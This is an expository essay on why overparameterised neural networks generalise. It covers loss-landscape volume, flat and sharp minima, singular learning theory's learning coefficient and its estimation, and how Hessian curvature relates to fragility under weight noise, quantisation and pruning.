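# Loss Landscape Volume, Brittleness and Simplicity Bias in Overparameterised Neural Networks

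## The argument in outline and the terms it needs

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. It passes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, through layers of simple arithmetic to produce an output, such as a guess at what the photograph shows. Training means adjusting the weights until the outputs match a set of examples. The loss is a number that measures how far the outputs are from matching. Every setting of the weights has a loss, so one can picture the loss as the height of a landscape spread over all possible settings. Since the 1990s researchers have studied the shape of this landscape to explain why trained networks work on inputs that were not in their training examples. One proposed explanation is that simple solutions take up far more of the low-loss volume than delicate ones do, and training ends up in the largest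 regions.

Training error is the share of the training examples that the network gets wrong. Test error is the share it gets wrong among examples not used in training, and a network with low test error is said to generalise. Networks are usually trained by gradient descent, which computes the slope of the loss with respect to every weight, moves all the weights a small step downhill, and repeats. Computing the slope over all the training examples is slow, so practitioners use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the slope at each step from a small random batch of examples and therefore follows a noisy path.

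### The generalisation puzzle

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained several image classifiers on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. One network had 1,649,402 weights, about 33 for every training image. With the usual safeguards against overfitting switched off, it reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 85.75% on the test images. They then replaced the training labels with random ones, so that a photograph of a frog might be labelled "truck", and trained the same network with the same settings. It again reached 100% on the training images, but its test accuracy was 9.78%, about what random guessing would give.

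Random labels hold no pattern, so the network can only have memorised them. This is a problem for the classical account of generalisation, which relies on limited capacity. If a family of models is too restricted to fit noise, a member that fits the real data has probably found a real pattern. That reasoning does not apply to a network that can fit noise perfectly. Explicit regularisation (penalties and other devices that discourage complicated fits) does not explain the network's generalisation either. When Zhang and colleagues added random cropping of the images and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, test accuracy rose modestly, from 85.75% to 89.05%. The network already generalised well without them.

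An overparameterised network has more weights than it needs to fit the training data, and many settings of those weights fit equally well. Some of these settings must perform terribly on new data. For example, if we trained a network with enough capacity on training images with their true labels and test images with scrambled labels, it would classify the training images correctly and the test images wrongly. Ordinary SGD, trained on the training images alone, doesn't explicitly rule out that setting, yet it finds one that generalises much better. Implicit regularisation is a preference among equally good fits that comes from the training procedure, without an explicit penalty. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, still consider the explanation of this success incomplete.

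### Room in parameter space

Parameter space has one axis for each weight, so a point in it is one complete setting of the weights. The parameter–function map takes each point to the function the network computes with those weights. This map is many-to-one. For example, swapping two units in a layer along with all their connections gives a different point but the same function. Changing the weights that feed a unit also leaves the function the same if the next layer multiplies that unit's output by zero.

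A solution's low-loss region is the set of nearby weight settings whose loss is at most ε above the solution's, where ε is a small tolerance, and V(ε) is the volume of that region. Defining volume requires a measure, usually either a uniform measure over a bounded box or a prior, which is a probability distribution over weight settings chosen before seeing any data. Bayesian learning reweights the prior by how well each setting accounts for the data, and the result is the posterior. Under a prior, a region's volume is the probability that a random draw lands in it. Guess-and-check is the learning method that makes such draws repeatedly until one fits the training data.

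Two hypothetical networks, A and B, each have ten weights between 0 and 1. Network A works whenever three particular weights are close to the right values, whatever the other seven are, while network B needs all ten to be close. If "close" means inside a window one-tenth wide, a random draw of the weights succeeds once in a thousand tries for A and once in ten billion for B, so A is ten million times as likely to succeed. If a lower loss is required and the windows shrink to one-hundredth, the odds become one in 10⁶ for A and one in 10²⁰ for B, and A is a hundred trillion times as likely to succeed.

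A has effective dimension 3 and B has effective dimension 10. In general, V(ε) shrinks roughly as ε^λ, where λ is the learning coefficient, and the effective dimension is 2λ. The effective dimension equals the number of weights when the loss curves upward in every direction. If the loss stays constant along some direction, or rises more slowly than quadratically, that direction is degenerate and the effective dimension is smaller. A has seven degenerate directions. *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, an introduction to the mathematics of such cases, recommends picturing valleys with constant loss along the bottom, because real networks have few isolated bowls.

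Older terms describe the same landscape by its curvature. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its eigenvalues, written h, give the curvature along its eigenvectors. A solution is flat if the curvature around it is low and sharp if the curvature is high, by a stated measure such as the largest eigenvalue or the sum of all the eigenvalues.

### Four links

The explanation from volume is a chain of four claims.

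1. The volume of a low-loss region shrinks with the tolerance at a rate set by the effective dimension.
2. Solutions in small regions are fragile.
3. Simple functions fill more volume than complicated ones.
4. Gradient descent tends to end where the volume is large.

Each step of the argument can fail even if the others hold. In the ten-weight example the steps seem to be a single step, and informal versions of the argument often present them that way.

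The scaling law describes what happens as ε becomes very small, so it may not determine which of two regions is larger at the loss that training reaches. If A's three windows are still one-tenth wide, but B's ten weights are so loosely constrained that each window is nine-tenths wide, B fills about 35% of the box and A fills 0.1%. A becomes larger than B only once every window has shrunk by a factor of about 2.3. When the windows have shrunk tenfold, A is nearly thirty thousand times as large as B.

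A can also have more volume than B and still be more fragile. Suppose that two of A's windows are a tenth wide and the third is a millionth, while all ten of B's are a tenth. A still has a hundred times B's volume. But changing the weight with the narrowest window by one-thousandth breaks A, while B survives the same change to any of its weights if they sit near the middle of their windows.

Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that a function's description length depends on the description language, and that no language-independent fact determines which functions are simple. A function that takes one line of computer code may take many exact weights in a particular network. The claim that simple functions fill more volume is close to a tautology if "simple" just means "needs few exact weights", but with an independent measure of simplicity it is an empirical claim that could be false. The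 same caution applies to simplicity bias, the tendency of a learner to end up with simple functions among all those that fit the data.

Gradient descent follows a path from a starting point rather than drawing points at random. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which volume cannot determine which solution it reaches. In a linear model with more weights than examples, the Hessian is identical at every solution, so no solution is flatter than another. Yet SGD that starts with all weights at zero reaches the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. For neural networks, a research summary from IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, describes a result that SGD has no inherent preference for flatness. According to this result, SGD settles where the gradient varies little from batch to batch, and whether such places are flat or sharp depends on the noise in the training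 labels. *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* acknowledges that much of the theory of degenerate solutions concerns Bayesian learning, and its author's greatest doubt is how that theory applies to SGD.

The volume hypothesis, which combines several of these links, is that trained networks generalise mainly because well-generalising solutions fill most of the low-loss volume. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) traces it to Chiang and colleagues (2022), who tested it on small tasks by comparing gradient descent with methods such as guess-and-check. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) distinguishes it from the flat minima hypothesis, which is that flat solutions do better on new inputs. The distinction is useful because large regions could dominate the landscape without containing the solutions that generalise well.

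Even if all four links hold, they only show that networks learn simple functions. Explaining low test error requires a further premise, that simple functions predict well. The classical theorems tie good generalisation to the limited capacity of a family of models, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of a single model. They regard the premise as a substantive assumption about the world, or about the data people collect, and think the word "simplicity" makes it look like a familiar principle.

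### What brittleness can mean

Brittleness is loss of performance under a small change, and its exact meaning depends on what changes. In the most direct sense, a network is brittle if it stops working when we add random noise to its weights or round them to fewer digits. Volume is clearly related to this kind of brittleness, though the example of the millionth-wide window shows that the two are not the same.

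Further training also moves the weights, but the new data determine the direction. Network B could keep its abilities if training on the new examples leaves its ten exact weights unchanged, while Network A could lose its abilities quickly if the new gradient happens to point along one of the three weights that matter. A test with random noise would do little to predict either outcome.

The input can also change, such as through noise in a photograph, while the weights stay fixed. The connection with volume is much looser for these changes. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which pass on a positive sum unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Multiplying all the weights into such a unit by ten and dividing all the weights out of it by ten does not change the function the network computes, so the network responds to every input, clean or noisy, as before. But the unit's activity is now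 ten times larger, and at a solution that fits the data exactly, the squared-error loss curves a hundred times more steeply along the outgoing weights. *Are Flat Minima an Illusion?*, a 2026 preprint, uses such rescalings to argue against flatness as a cause of generalisation, since they can increase the Hessian by two orders of magnitude without altering a prediction.

### Where the argument came from

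The idea that it is a good sign when a network's weights can be imprecise began with an argument about message length. In *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (1993), Hinton and van Camp imagined a sender who knows the inputs and the correct outputs and a receiver who knows only the inputs. The sender transmits a network's weights, followed by corrections for the network's errors. By this measure, the best network is the one that makes the whole message shortest. A weight that tolerates error takes fewer bits to send because the sender can state it less precisely.

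In the ten-weight example, placing a weight in a window one-tenth wide costs log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. Network A then costs 10 bits and network B costs 33. A region that fills a fraction V of the space costs −log₂ V bits, so description length in this sense is volume on a logarithmic scale. (Hinton and van Camp used a bell-shaped spread of acceptable values for each weight in place of a window, and charged for the divergence between that posterior spread and an agreed prior.)

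Hinton and van Camp tried the method on a task with very little data: predicting the effectiveness of peptide molecules from 105 training cases, with a network of 521 weights. On their error scale, always guessing the average scores about 1. The network scored 0.967 without any penalty and 0.286 with the description-length penalty, slightly better than the 0.317 they got from carefully tuned weight decay. But the solution with the shortest message had every weight but one equal and negative, and it predicted no better than guessing the average. They called this "a serious embarrassment" for the principle or for their way of describing weights. It shows that a network can have a short description in a chosen code and still be useless for prediction. It doesn't show that the simpler of two equally good fits can predict worse, because this solution also fitted the training data badly.

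Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Flat Minima*, restated the idea in terms of the loss landscape. They called a minimum sharp if its weights must be specified with high precision, and flat if many of them need only low precision. They drew a box around a solution, as wide along each weight's axis as it could be without changing the outputs by more than a tolerable amount, and took the negative logarithm of the box's volume as the number of bits needed to describe the weights. Their training method penalised small boxes.

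One of their tests used 200 noisy points from two classes, where no method could get below 9.27% test error. Ten ordinary networks ended between 1.10 and 1.37 percentage points above that floor. Ten networks trained from the same starting weights with the penalty ended within 0.25 points of it, after the penalty had effectively removed all but one of their hidden units. This is decent evidence, on a small problem, that seeking large boxes helps. It doesn't support the idea that gradient descent finds them without the penalty, since training kept adjusting the ordinary networks' weights to the outliers.

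That idea is central to *Loss landscapes and understanding deep learning* (beren, 2023), an essay in which the AI researcher Beren Millidge set out nearly the whole argument in a few paragraphs and marked it "Pretty uncertain". The more gently the loss curves in a direction, the further the low-loss region extends that way. Widths multiply across dimensions, so a region 10% wider than another in each of a thousand directions has about 10⁴¹ times the volume. A random starting point is therefore likely to lie closest to a very flat region, and SGD will probably converge there. If SGD converges to a worse solution, its noise will slowly carry it across the connected set of solutions, and it will spend time in each region in proportion to that region's volume. Millidge offers this drift as an explanation of grokking, in which test error falls long after training error has stopped falling.

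The argument is attractive, but beren passes quickly over its weak points. The set of starting points from which the downhill path leads to a region determines where training ends, and that set need not grow with the region's volume. The drift spreads evenly only if the noise is equally strong in all directions, which the result summarised by IAIFI gives reason to doubt for SGD. Simplicity hardly comes up in the argument. The reason beren gives for why flat regions generalise is "greater robustness to noise in the data and maybe other reasons?", which moves from tolerance of changed weights to tolerance of changed data without an argument to connect them.

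The essay's volume formula assumes that the loss curves upward in every direction. One reader replied that real networks may have many Hessian eigenvalues equal to zero, in which case the formula fails. The reader pointed to singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that can handle such cases.

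## How the volume of a low-loss region scales with tolerance

### A bowl that curves in every direction

Beren's volume formula fails when a Hessian eigenvalue is zero, and its derivation explains why. Near a solution, the loss of a smooth network is approximately quadratic. Let d be the number of weights and let uᵢ be the distance moved along the i-th eigenvector of the Hessian. The loss then exceeds the solution's by ½(h₁u₁² + … + h_d u_d²), and the low-loss region is the set of points where this sum is at most ε. That set is an ellipsoid which reaches a distance √(2ε/hᵢ) along the i-th eigenvector. Its volume is the product of these distances times C_d, the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions:

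V(ε) = C_d (2ε)^(d/2) / √(h₁h₂⋯h_d)

In 1,000 dimensions, halving every curvature multiplies the volume by 2^500, or about 3 × 10^150, and halving the tolerance divides the volume by the same factor.

If one eigenvalue is zero, the formula gives an infinite volume. The true volume is finite, because either the loss eventually rises in that direction or the region extends to the edge of the box.

### Degenerate directions

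In the simplest case, each direction contributes to the loss separately. If the loss rises as u² along a direction, a tolerance of ε allows a range proportional to ε^(1/2). If it rises as u⁴, the range is proportional to ε^(1/4), and if it is constant, the range is the full width of the box for any ε. The exponents add, so the volume for a network with 100 quadratic directions, 100 quartic ones and 800 constant ones shrinks as ε^75, compared with ε^500 if all 1,000 directions were quadratic.

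Weights usually interact, though. For example, a network might have one input x and one hidden unit that squares its input. With weight w₂ into the unit and w₁ out of it, the output is w₁w₂²x². If the correct output is always zero, the squared error is proportional to w₁²w₂⁴. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) compares the loss L = w₁²w₂⁴ with the ordinary bowl L = w₁² + w₂². For both losses, the area where L is below a given tolerance is easy to calculate on the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1.

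For the bowl, the low-loss region is a disc of radius √ε, with area πε. For the other loss, the region is the set where |w₁|w₂² is at most √ε. When |w₂| is below ε^(1/4), every value of w₁ in the square qualifies, which gives a strip of area 4ε^(1/4). Outside the strip, w₁ must lie between −√ε/w₂² and √ε/w₂². Integrating the length of that range over the rest of the square adds 4ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2), so the total area is 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2).

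At ε = 0.01, the disc has an area of about 0.031 and the other region has an area of about 2.13, which is more than half of the square. At ε = 0.0001, the areas are about 0.00031 and 0.76. Reducing the tolerance by a factor of 100 shrinks the disc by a factor of 100 but the other region by less than a factor of 3. Every entry of the Hessian of w₁²w₂⁴ is zero at the origin, so the curvature there gives no information about this difference.

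### The learning coefficient and its multiplicity

Sumio Watanabe, who founded singular learning theory, found the general law. As ε shrinks towards zero,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1)

where λ is the learning coefficient, the whole number m is its multiplicity and c is a constant prefactor. The coefficient is always a positive rational number. Lau and colleagues apply the law to the neighbourhood of a single solution, which gives the local learning coefficient. The loss in the law is the average over the whole distribution of data, which a finite training set only approximates.

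The disc has λ = 1 and the region for w₁²w₂⁴ has λ = ¼. Both have multiplicity m = 1, so their areas have no logarithmic factor. One appears when two ways of keeping the loss low share the smallest exponent, as in L = w₁²w₂². This loss has λ = ½ and m = 2, and the area is 4√ε(1 + ½ ln(1/ε)). At ε = 0.0001 the area is about 0.22, compared with 0.04 for L = w₁², which has the same λ but m = 1.

The local λ can vary between solutions that compute the same function. For example, the loss w₁²w₂⁴ is zero along both axes. At points where w₁ = 0 and w₂ ≠ 0, the loss is quadratic across the axis and λ is ½. At every point where w₂ = 0, including the origin, λ is ¼. λ also depends on the target function. *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities* (Graziani, 2026) covers the same small network, but with a hidden unit that raises its input to the power r. There, λ is 1/(2r) when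 the target is the zero function and ½ when it is any other function the network can compute.

Because a region's description length is −log₂ V bits, halving an already small ε adds λ bits to it. For a bowl in 1,000 dimensions, each halving adds 500 bits. In the ten-weight example, with quadratic losses, it adds 1.5 bits for network A and 5 for network B. For w₁²w₂⁴, the increase approaches a quarter of a bit as ε shrinks, but the exact area formula gives 0.21 bits for the step from ε = 0.01 to 0.005 and 0.24 bits for the step from 0.0001 to 0.00005. The exponent at a finite tolerance therefore differs slightly from the limit, even for this two-weight loss.

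Lau and colleagues prove that any smooth, invertible change of coordinates leaves λ unchanged. Rescaling the weights around a ReLU unit can make a solution look a hundred times sharper, but it therefore doesn't change λ. Such changes of coordinates can, however, change the prefactor.

### Why a smaller exponent need not mean a larger region

In the ten-weight example, B could be larger than A until the windows shrank far enough. In general, the prefactors determine how small the tolerance must be before the region with the lower exponent becomes the larger one. Suppose one region has λ = 40, another has λ = 50, and the first region's prefactor is 10^-15 times the second's. The ratio of the first volume to the second is 10^-15 × ε^-10, which exceeds 1 only when ε is below about 0.03. At ε = 0.1 the second region is 100,000 times as large as the first, despite its higher exponent. At ε = 0.001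 the first is 10^15 times as large as the second.

Modest differences in curvature can produce a prefactor ratio of 10^-15. If 80 directions each have about 2.4 times the curvature, the volume is multiplied by about 10^-15. Lau and colleagues describe the curvature constant as less significant than the exponent, which is true as the tolerance approaches zero but not always at a finite tolerance.

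### Estimating the local coefficient

Measuring V(ε) by sampling random points from a box is infeasible for a large network, because almost none of them would land in the low-loss region. Lau and colleagues instead estimate λ from points sampled near the solution.

Suppose that V(ε) = cε^λ, and that we sample weight settings with probability proportional to e^(−tE), where E is the excess of the loss over the solution's loss and t is a positive number. Then E follows a gamma distribution with mean λ/t, which doesn't depend on c, so multiplying the average of E by t gives λ.

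In the estimator, t is nβ, where n is the number of training examples and β = 1/log n:

estimated λ = nβ × (average loss over the samples − loss at the solution)

The sampling density is proportional to exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²), where L is the training loss and w* is the solution. The second term pulls the samples towards w* so that they don't drift to another solution, and γ sets the strength of this pull.

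1. Train the network and record its loss at the solution w*.
2. Starting from w*, repeatedly move the weights a small step downhill on a random batch of examples, add a pull back towards w*, and add random noise. This is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD).
3. Discard the early part of the path, called the burn-in, and average the loss over the rest.
4. Subtract the loss at w* and multiply by nβ.

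The estimate depends on β, γ, the step size, the batch size, the number of steps and the length of the burn-in. For a quadratic bowl, a direction with curvature h contributes ½ × nβh/(nβh + γ) to the estimate, when it should contribute ½. With 50,000 examples, nβ is about 4,600. If γ = 1, a direction with curvature 0.01 contributes nearly ½, one with curvature 0.0002 contributes about ¼, and one with curvature 0.00001 contributes almost nothing. A direction with curvature far below γ/(nβ) therefore looks degenerate in the estimate, even though it is slightly curved.

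### Checks against known values

Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, tested the estimator on deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear units. Such a network only multiplies its input by a chain of matrices. The function is simple, but many chains have the same product, so the loss landscape is highly degenerate. Miki Aoyagi had already derived λ for these networks, so Furman and Lau could check their estimates against the correct values. They generated networks with random depths and widths, drew the weights from a normal distribution, and reduced each matrix to a random lower rank with probability one half. The estimates tracked Aoyagi's values in networks of up to 100 million weights, and also when SGD had to find the solution first.

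SGLD's random batches mean its samples are not formally guaranteed to come from the right distribution, so Furman and Lau also compared it with an older sampler that computes the gradient over all the data. The two samplers gave nearly identical estimates on a ReLU network with two hidden layers of twenty units, for training sets of 100 to 100,000 examples. In a third test, they rescaled adjacent ReLU layers by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude, and the estimate stayed the same. They had to set each layer's step size by hand to match the rescaling, which can't be done for a network whose scales are unknown.

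This is good evidence for linear networks, with one small gap. Aoyagi's formula gives the smallest local λ among all the best solutions, while the estimator measures λ at one of them. Furman and Lau expected the two values to be close but could not be certain. They leave open how accurate the estimator is for nonlinear networks, because no exact values exist for deep nonlinear networks of realistic size. Lau and colleagues therefore say that they cannot calibrate their estimates for ResNet18, a standard image classifier, and they only compare estimates between networks whose training differs in a single setting.

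### Exact values and bounds from 2026

*Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) provides a harder test. It gives exact values of λ for very small polynomial networks with one to five layers that all share the same weights. The true λ falls as layers are added. SGLD underestimated it in every configuration. With squaring units, the error was 9.7% for one layer and 75.2% for five.

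The estimator can succeed with 100 million weights yet fail badly in a two-dimensional model, probably because the loss rises so slowly in the smaller model. Repeating the weights makes the loss extremely flat near the origin, so the scaling law may hold only at tolerances far below those the sampler explores. The two-weight example above has a smaller error in the same direction, with 0.21 instead of 0.25.

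Graziani's theorem gives conditions under which degeneracy lowers λ in larger polynomial networks. Some changes to the weights, called symmetries, never alter the function, such as scaling one layer up and the next one down. Let D be the number of weight directions left after removing these symmetries. If each of the D directions changes the function to first order at every setting that computes the target function, then λ is exactly D/2, with multiplicity 1. If only r of them do so at some such setting in the interior of the permitted range, and that setting has no redundant units, then λ is at most (D + r)/4. This bound counts ½ for each of the r directions and ¼ for each of the others. So having more weights than necessary does not by itself produce the very low coefficients of the earlier examples.

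*Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) gives an upper bound on the local learning coefficient λ for networks with one hidden layer. Take a network with one input, one output and 128 hidden tanh units (tanh is a smooth S-shaped function), and let the target be zero. The power series of tanh has terms in x, x³, x⁵ and so on. To compute the bound, we add the degrees of these terms, lowest first, until they total 128, the number of weights coming into the hidden units. The first eleven degrees add up to 1 + 3 + … + 21 = 121, and the remaining 7 counts as 7/23 of the next term. The bound is half the number of terms counted, which gives (11 + 7/23)/2 ≈ 5.65. With a single input, this value is exact and agrees with earlier work by Aoyagi.

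The network has 256 weights, so λ would be 128 if the loss were quadratic in all of them. The figure of 5.65 applies at the point where all the weights are zero. The network computes the same function when the outgoing weights are zero and the incoming ones are nonzero and all differ in size, but the loss is then quadratic in the 128 outgoing weights and constant in the incoming ones, which gives λ = 64.

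With more inputs the bound can be loose. For a linear network with 100 inputs, 100 hidden units and 100 outputs, and a target of zero, Kurumadani's bound is 5,000 and the true value is 3,750.

### Vaintrob's objection

Dmitry Vaintrob uses the same 128-unit tanh network in his post *Learning zero, and what SLT (singular learning theory) gets wrong about it*. He accepts that the estimator measures the size of the low-loss region at a given tolerance, but disputes that its value for networks of realistic size is λ, which is a property of the limit.

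Vaintrob starts by writing the network's output, for normally distributed inputs, as a sum of Hermite polynomials, a standard family in which each successive curve has more wiggles. The loss is the sum of their squared coefficients. In a tanh network these coefficients shrink so fast that, at any ordinary tolerance, only the first few can push the loss above ε. The 256 weights then have only a few effective degrees of freedom, so the estimate is low. As the tolerance tightens, more polynomials matter and the estimate rises. Vaintrob predicted that it grows as the square of log n until it levels off at λ. A sampling experiment supported this prediction, though he warned that sampling at such low tolerances is finicky and that his measurement could be flawed.

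The post gave the limiting value as 64 and concluded that reaching it would take an astronomical amount of data. A reader showed that the true λ is far smaller. Vaintrob replied in the comments, "You are absolutely right", and added that Watanabe had emailed him the same correction. Kurumadani's formula gives λ = 5.65, although it strictly requires inputs from a bounded range. Vaintrob maintained that the fundamental problem remains, and the reader was inclined to agree but had not checked the mathematics.

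A rough calculation supports them. Ignoring constant factors, the exponent 5.65 comes from settings in which the incoming weights have a typical size of ε^(1/46), where 46 is twice the degree of the last term in the shopping problem. The scaling law is accurate only when that size is small. A typical size of one half requires an ε of about 10^-14, and one tenth requires 10^-46. With 50,000 training examples, the estimator would sample at an excess loss of around 10^-3. The correction makes the gap between the estimate and the limit much narrower than the post claimed, but the estimator would still sample at too high a loss to measure the limit.

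The reader also pointed out that the argument depends on λ growing with the width of the network, which it does not do in a two-layer linear network. Vaintrob agreed that λ is much lower there, and the post itself makes an exception for highly symmetric tasks on linear models. The tests on deep linear networks are therefore less reassuring, since those may be the cases where the limit is reached early. In an earlier post, *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, he argued that even linear networks can fail to reach the limit. The theory's prediction is clean when some of the target matrix's singular values (the factors by which it stretches its input in different directions) are exactly zero and the rest are well above zero. Furman and Lau built exact zeros into many of their matrices. In matrices from trained networks, according to Vaintrob, the singular values decline gradually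 as a power law, and he found that the limiting formula then gets even the rate of scaling wrong.

He also objects that exact degeneracy is unstable. Adding 10⁻⁶(w₁² + w₂²) to the loss w₁²w₂⁴ hardly changes the area of the region at ε = 10⁻⁴. But once ε is below about 10⁻⁹, the region is nearly a disc, and λ is 1 instead of ¼. Any small mismatch between network and task could have a similar effect. The limiting λ would then be high, but the volume would scale as if λ were low at every tolerance that matters in practice.

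A commenter replied that Zhongtian Chen and Daniel Murfet had already studied how the estimate depends on which modes are visible. Vaintrob liked their paper but thought it addressed a different issue, because it still describes the geometry of a landscape, only with a truncated loss. *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026), which studies fine-tuning a network by training a pair of thin matrices, supports his practical point. With finite data, the effective coefficient varies with β, particularly in deep learning, so the result of a method that combines several values of β depends on which values the researcher picks. The 2026 paper proposes a correction for this variation.

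For the argument from volume, an estimate at a finite tolerance may be more useful than the limit, since training also stops at a finite loss. This estimate is approximately the slope of log V against log ε at that tolerance. Two regions with the same slope can still differ enormously in volume. Vaintrob notes that one can recover the missing information by measuring the slope at many tolerances and adding up the results. Other researchers have estimated local volumes directly.

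## When a small region makes a solution fragile

A direct estimate of volume can show which of two low-loss regions is larger, but not which solution breaks more easily when its weights change. In the ten-weight example, A could have a hundred times B's volume and still fail because one of its windows is a millionth wide. More generally, under the quadratic approximation, volume depends on the product of the curvatures, while the damage from noise depends on their sum.

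### The sum and the product of the curvatures

Suppose we add independent random noise to every weight, with mean zero and variance σ². Its component uᵢ along each eigenvector of the Hessian then also has mean zero and variance σ². The loss rises by ½(h₁u₁² + … + h_d u_d²), and the average of each uᵢ² is σ², so

expected rise in loss ≈ ½σ²(h₁ + h₂ + … + h_d)

The sum in brackets is the trace of the Hessian. *Visualizing, Rethinking, and Mining the Loss Landscape of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) gives the same formula and compares two noise levels on trained networks. At the lower level, the changes in loss were centred close to zero, and at ten times that level almost all were increases. This is probably because training stops slightly short of the minimum, so a small random step can raise or lower the loss along the remaining slope. The effect of curvature grows with the square of the step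 size and dominates for larger steps.

The volume of the region is inversely proportional to the square root of the determinant, which is the product of the eigenvalues. Three solutions with two weights each are enough to show that the two quantities differ. The table uses a tolerance of ε = 0.01, noise with σ = 0.1, and steps of length 0.1.

| Curvatures | Area of low-loss region | Average rise under noise | Largest rise from one step |
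|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 0.01 | 0.063 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.063 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| 2 and 2 | 0.031 | 0.020 | 0.010 |

The first solution is about 50 times as fragile under random noise as the second, even though their regions have equal volume. It is also 25 times as fragile as the third, whose region has half the volume. The first solution's region is a long, thin ellipse, so noise easily pushes the weights out of it along the narrow direction.

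Volume still limits how sturdy a solution can be. The average of positive numbers is never less than their geometric mean, so the expected rise in loss is at least ½σ²d(h₁h₂⋯h_d)^(1/d). A very small region therefore guarantees some fragility. A large region can also be fragile, because many gentle directions can keep the volume large even when one direction is steep.

The limit is also weak in high dimensions, because of the d-th root. In beren's example, one region is 10% wider than the other in each of a thousand directions. A random draw between the two would almost always land in the wider region, but its curvatures are lower by a factor of only 1.21, so the same noise does just 17% less damage there.

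In some cases, the solution with the smaller region is also more fragile. If every curvature of one solution is at least as large as the matching curvature of another, the first has the smaller region and the larger expected rise. The same is true when the curved directions all have similar curvature and the solutions differ mainly in how many they have. With three curved directions of curvature h, the expected rise is 1.5hσ², and with ten it is 5hσ². The informal argument is about this second case, so it depends on the curvatures being similar.

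*How noise affects the Hessian spectrum in overparameterized neural networks* (Wei and Schwab, 2019) models a valley of connected solutions whose walls vary in steepness along its floor. Under the paper's assumptions, the noise in SGD lowers the trace of the Hessian on average, while noise of equal strength in every curved direction lowers the determinant of its nonzero part. A training method could therefore lower one more than the other.

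In practice, the choice of measure can remove this distinction. The full determinant is zero if any direction is flat, so *Roughness Index for Loss Landscapes of Neural Network Models* (2021) describes a substitute that multiplies only the largest eigenvalues. If we keep only the largest eigenvalue for each solution in the table, the first scores 100 and the second scores 1, although their regions have the same area. The truncated product is closer to a measure of fragility than of volume.

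### Worst-case steps, rounding and pruning

A worst-case change of length r to the weights follows the Hessian eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue and raises the loss by ½r² times that eigenvalue. A random change of the same length raises the loss on average by ½r² times the mean eigenvalue. If the largest eigenvalue is 100 and the mean is 0.01, the worst-case change raises the loss ten thousand times as much as a random one does on average.

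Wen, Ma and Li (2022), in *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?*, prove that penalising the worst-case rise in loss can lead to a different solution from penalising the average rise. In the limit of small changes, the first selects the solution whose Hessian has the smallest top eigenvalue, and the second selects the one whose Hessian has the smallest trace. Their example is the loss F₁x₃² + F₂x₄², where the steepnesses F₁ and F₂ depend on x₁ and x₂. One training method settled where F₁, the larger of the two, was lowest, and another settled where F₁ + F₂ was lowest.

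Rounding is closer to random noise. If we round every weight to a grid with spacing s, the errors lie between −s/2 and s/2 and have a variance of about s²/12. If the errors are independent, the expected rise in loss is s²/24 times the trace of the Hessian. One extra bit per weight halves the spacing and cuts the rise to a quarter.

In *HAWQ-V2*, Dong, Yao and colleagues (2019) compare the functions 100x² + y² and 100x² + 99y². The largest Hessian eigenvalue is 200 for both, but the traces are 202 and 398, so the same noise raises the second function almost twice as much. Their earlier method ranked a network's layers by largest eigenvalue, and the new one uses the average eigenvalue instead. They proved that the new ranking is correct for rounding errors of equal total size, assuming that each error is spread equally over all the eigenvectors of its layer, which may not be true of real errors.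 In Inception-V3, an image classifier, the average eigenvalue was orders of magnitude larger in the first four blocks than in some later ones, so storing every block with the same precision is wasteful.

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) use a different argument to connect degenerate directions to rounding. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, they estimate that a network with d weights needs about (λ/d) log₂(1/ε) bits per weight to stay within tolerance ε. Rounding is safe if the whole grid cell around the solution lies inside the low-loss region. They replace that condition with an easier one, that the cell's volume is no larger than the region's, and they present the argument as less formal than the preceding theorem on description length.

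The replacement matters because a cell can have less volume than the region and still extend outside it. For network A with quadratic losses, λ is 1.5, and with a tolerance of one millionth the formula gives 3 bits for each of the ten weights. But the three weights that matter must be correct to about one part in a thousand, which takes 10 bits each. If all ten weights get 3 bits, the expected loss is nearly four thousand times the tolerance. The formula's total of 30 bits is correct if we assign them all to those three weights. So λ describes how many bits a well-designed code needs, and a uniform grid can need many more.

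Pruning shrinks a network by setting weights to zero. Removing a weight w raises the loss by about ½Hw² if the other weights stay fixed, where H is the second derivative of the loss with respect to w. Le Cun, Denker and Solla used this estimate in *Optimal Brain Damage* (1989) because a weight's size alone is a poor guide to its importance. *Second order derivatives for network pruning* adds that small weights can be necessary for low error, and that Optimal Brain Damage ignores interactions between weights by treating the Hessian as diagonal.

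Those interactions can be large. Suppose the loss near a solution is ½(u₁² + 1.98u₁u₂ + u₂²), where u₁ and u₂ are the changes in two weights. The loss then depends almost entirely on the sum of the changes. If the first weight equals 1, setting it to zero raises the loss by 0.5 when the second weight stays fixed, but by only about 0.01 when the second weight rises by 0.99 to compensate. If the loss is exactly constant along some directions, the compensation can be complete. In a quadratic model with d weights and r curved directions, one can in general set d − r of the weights to zero without raising the loss, by moving along the flat directions. The number of flat directions therefore matters more than the trace for pruning with readjustment. In a real network the flat directions bend, so this count is reliable only if the required moves are small.

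### Memorised items and general rules

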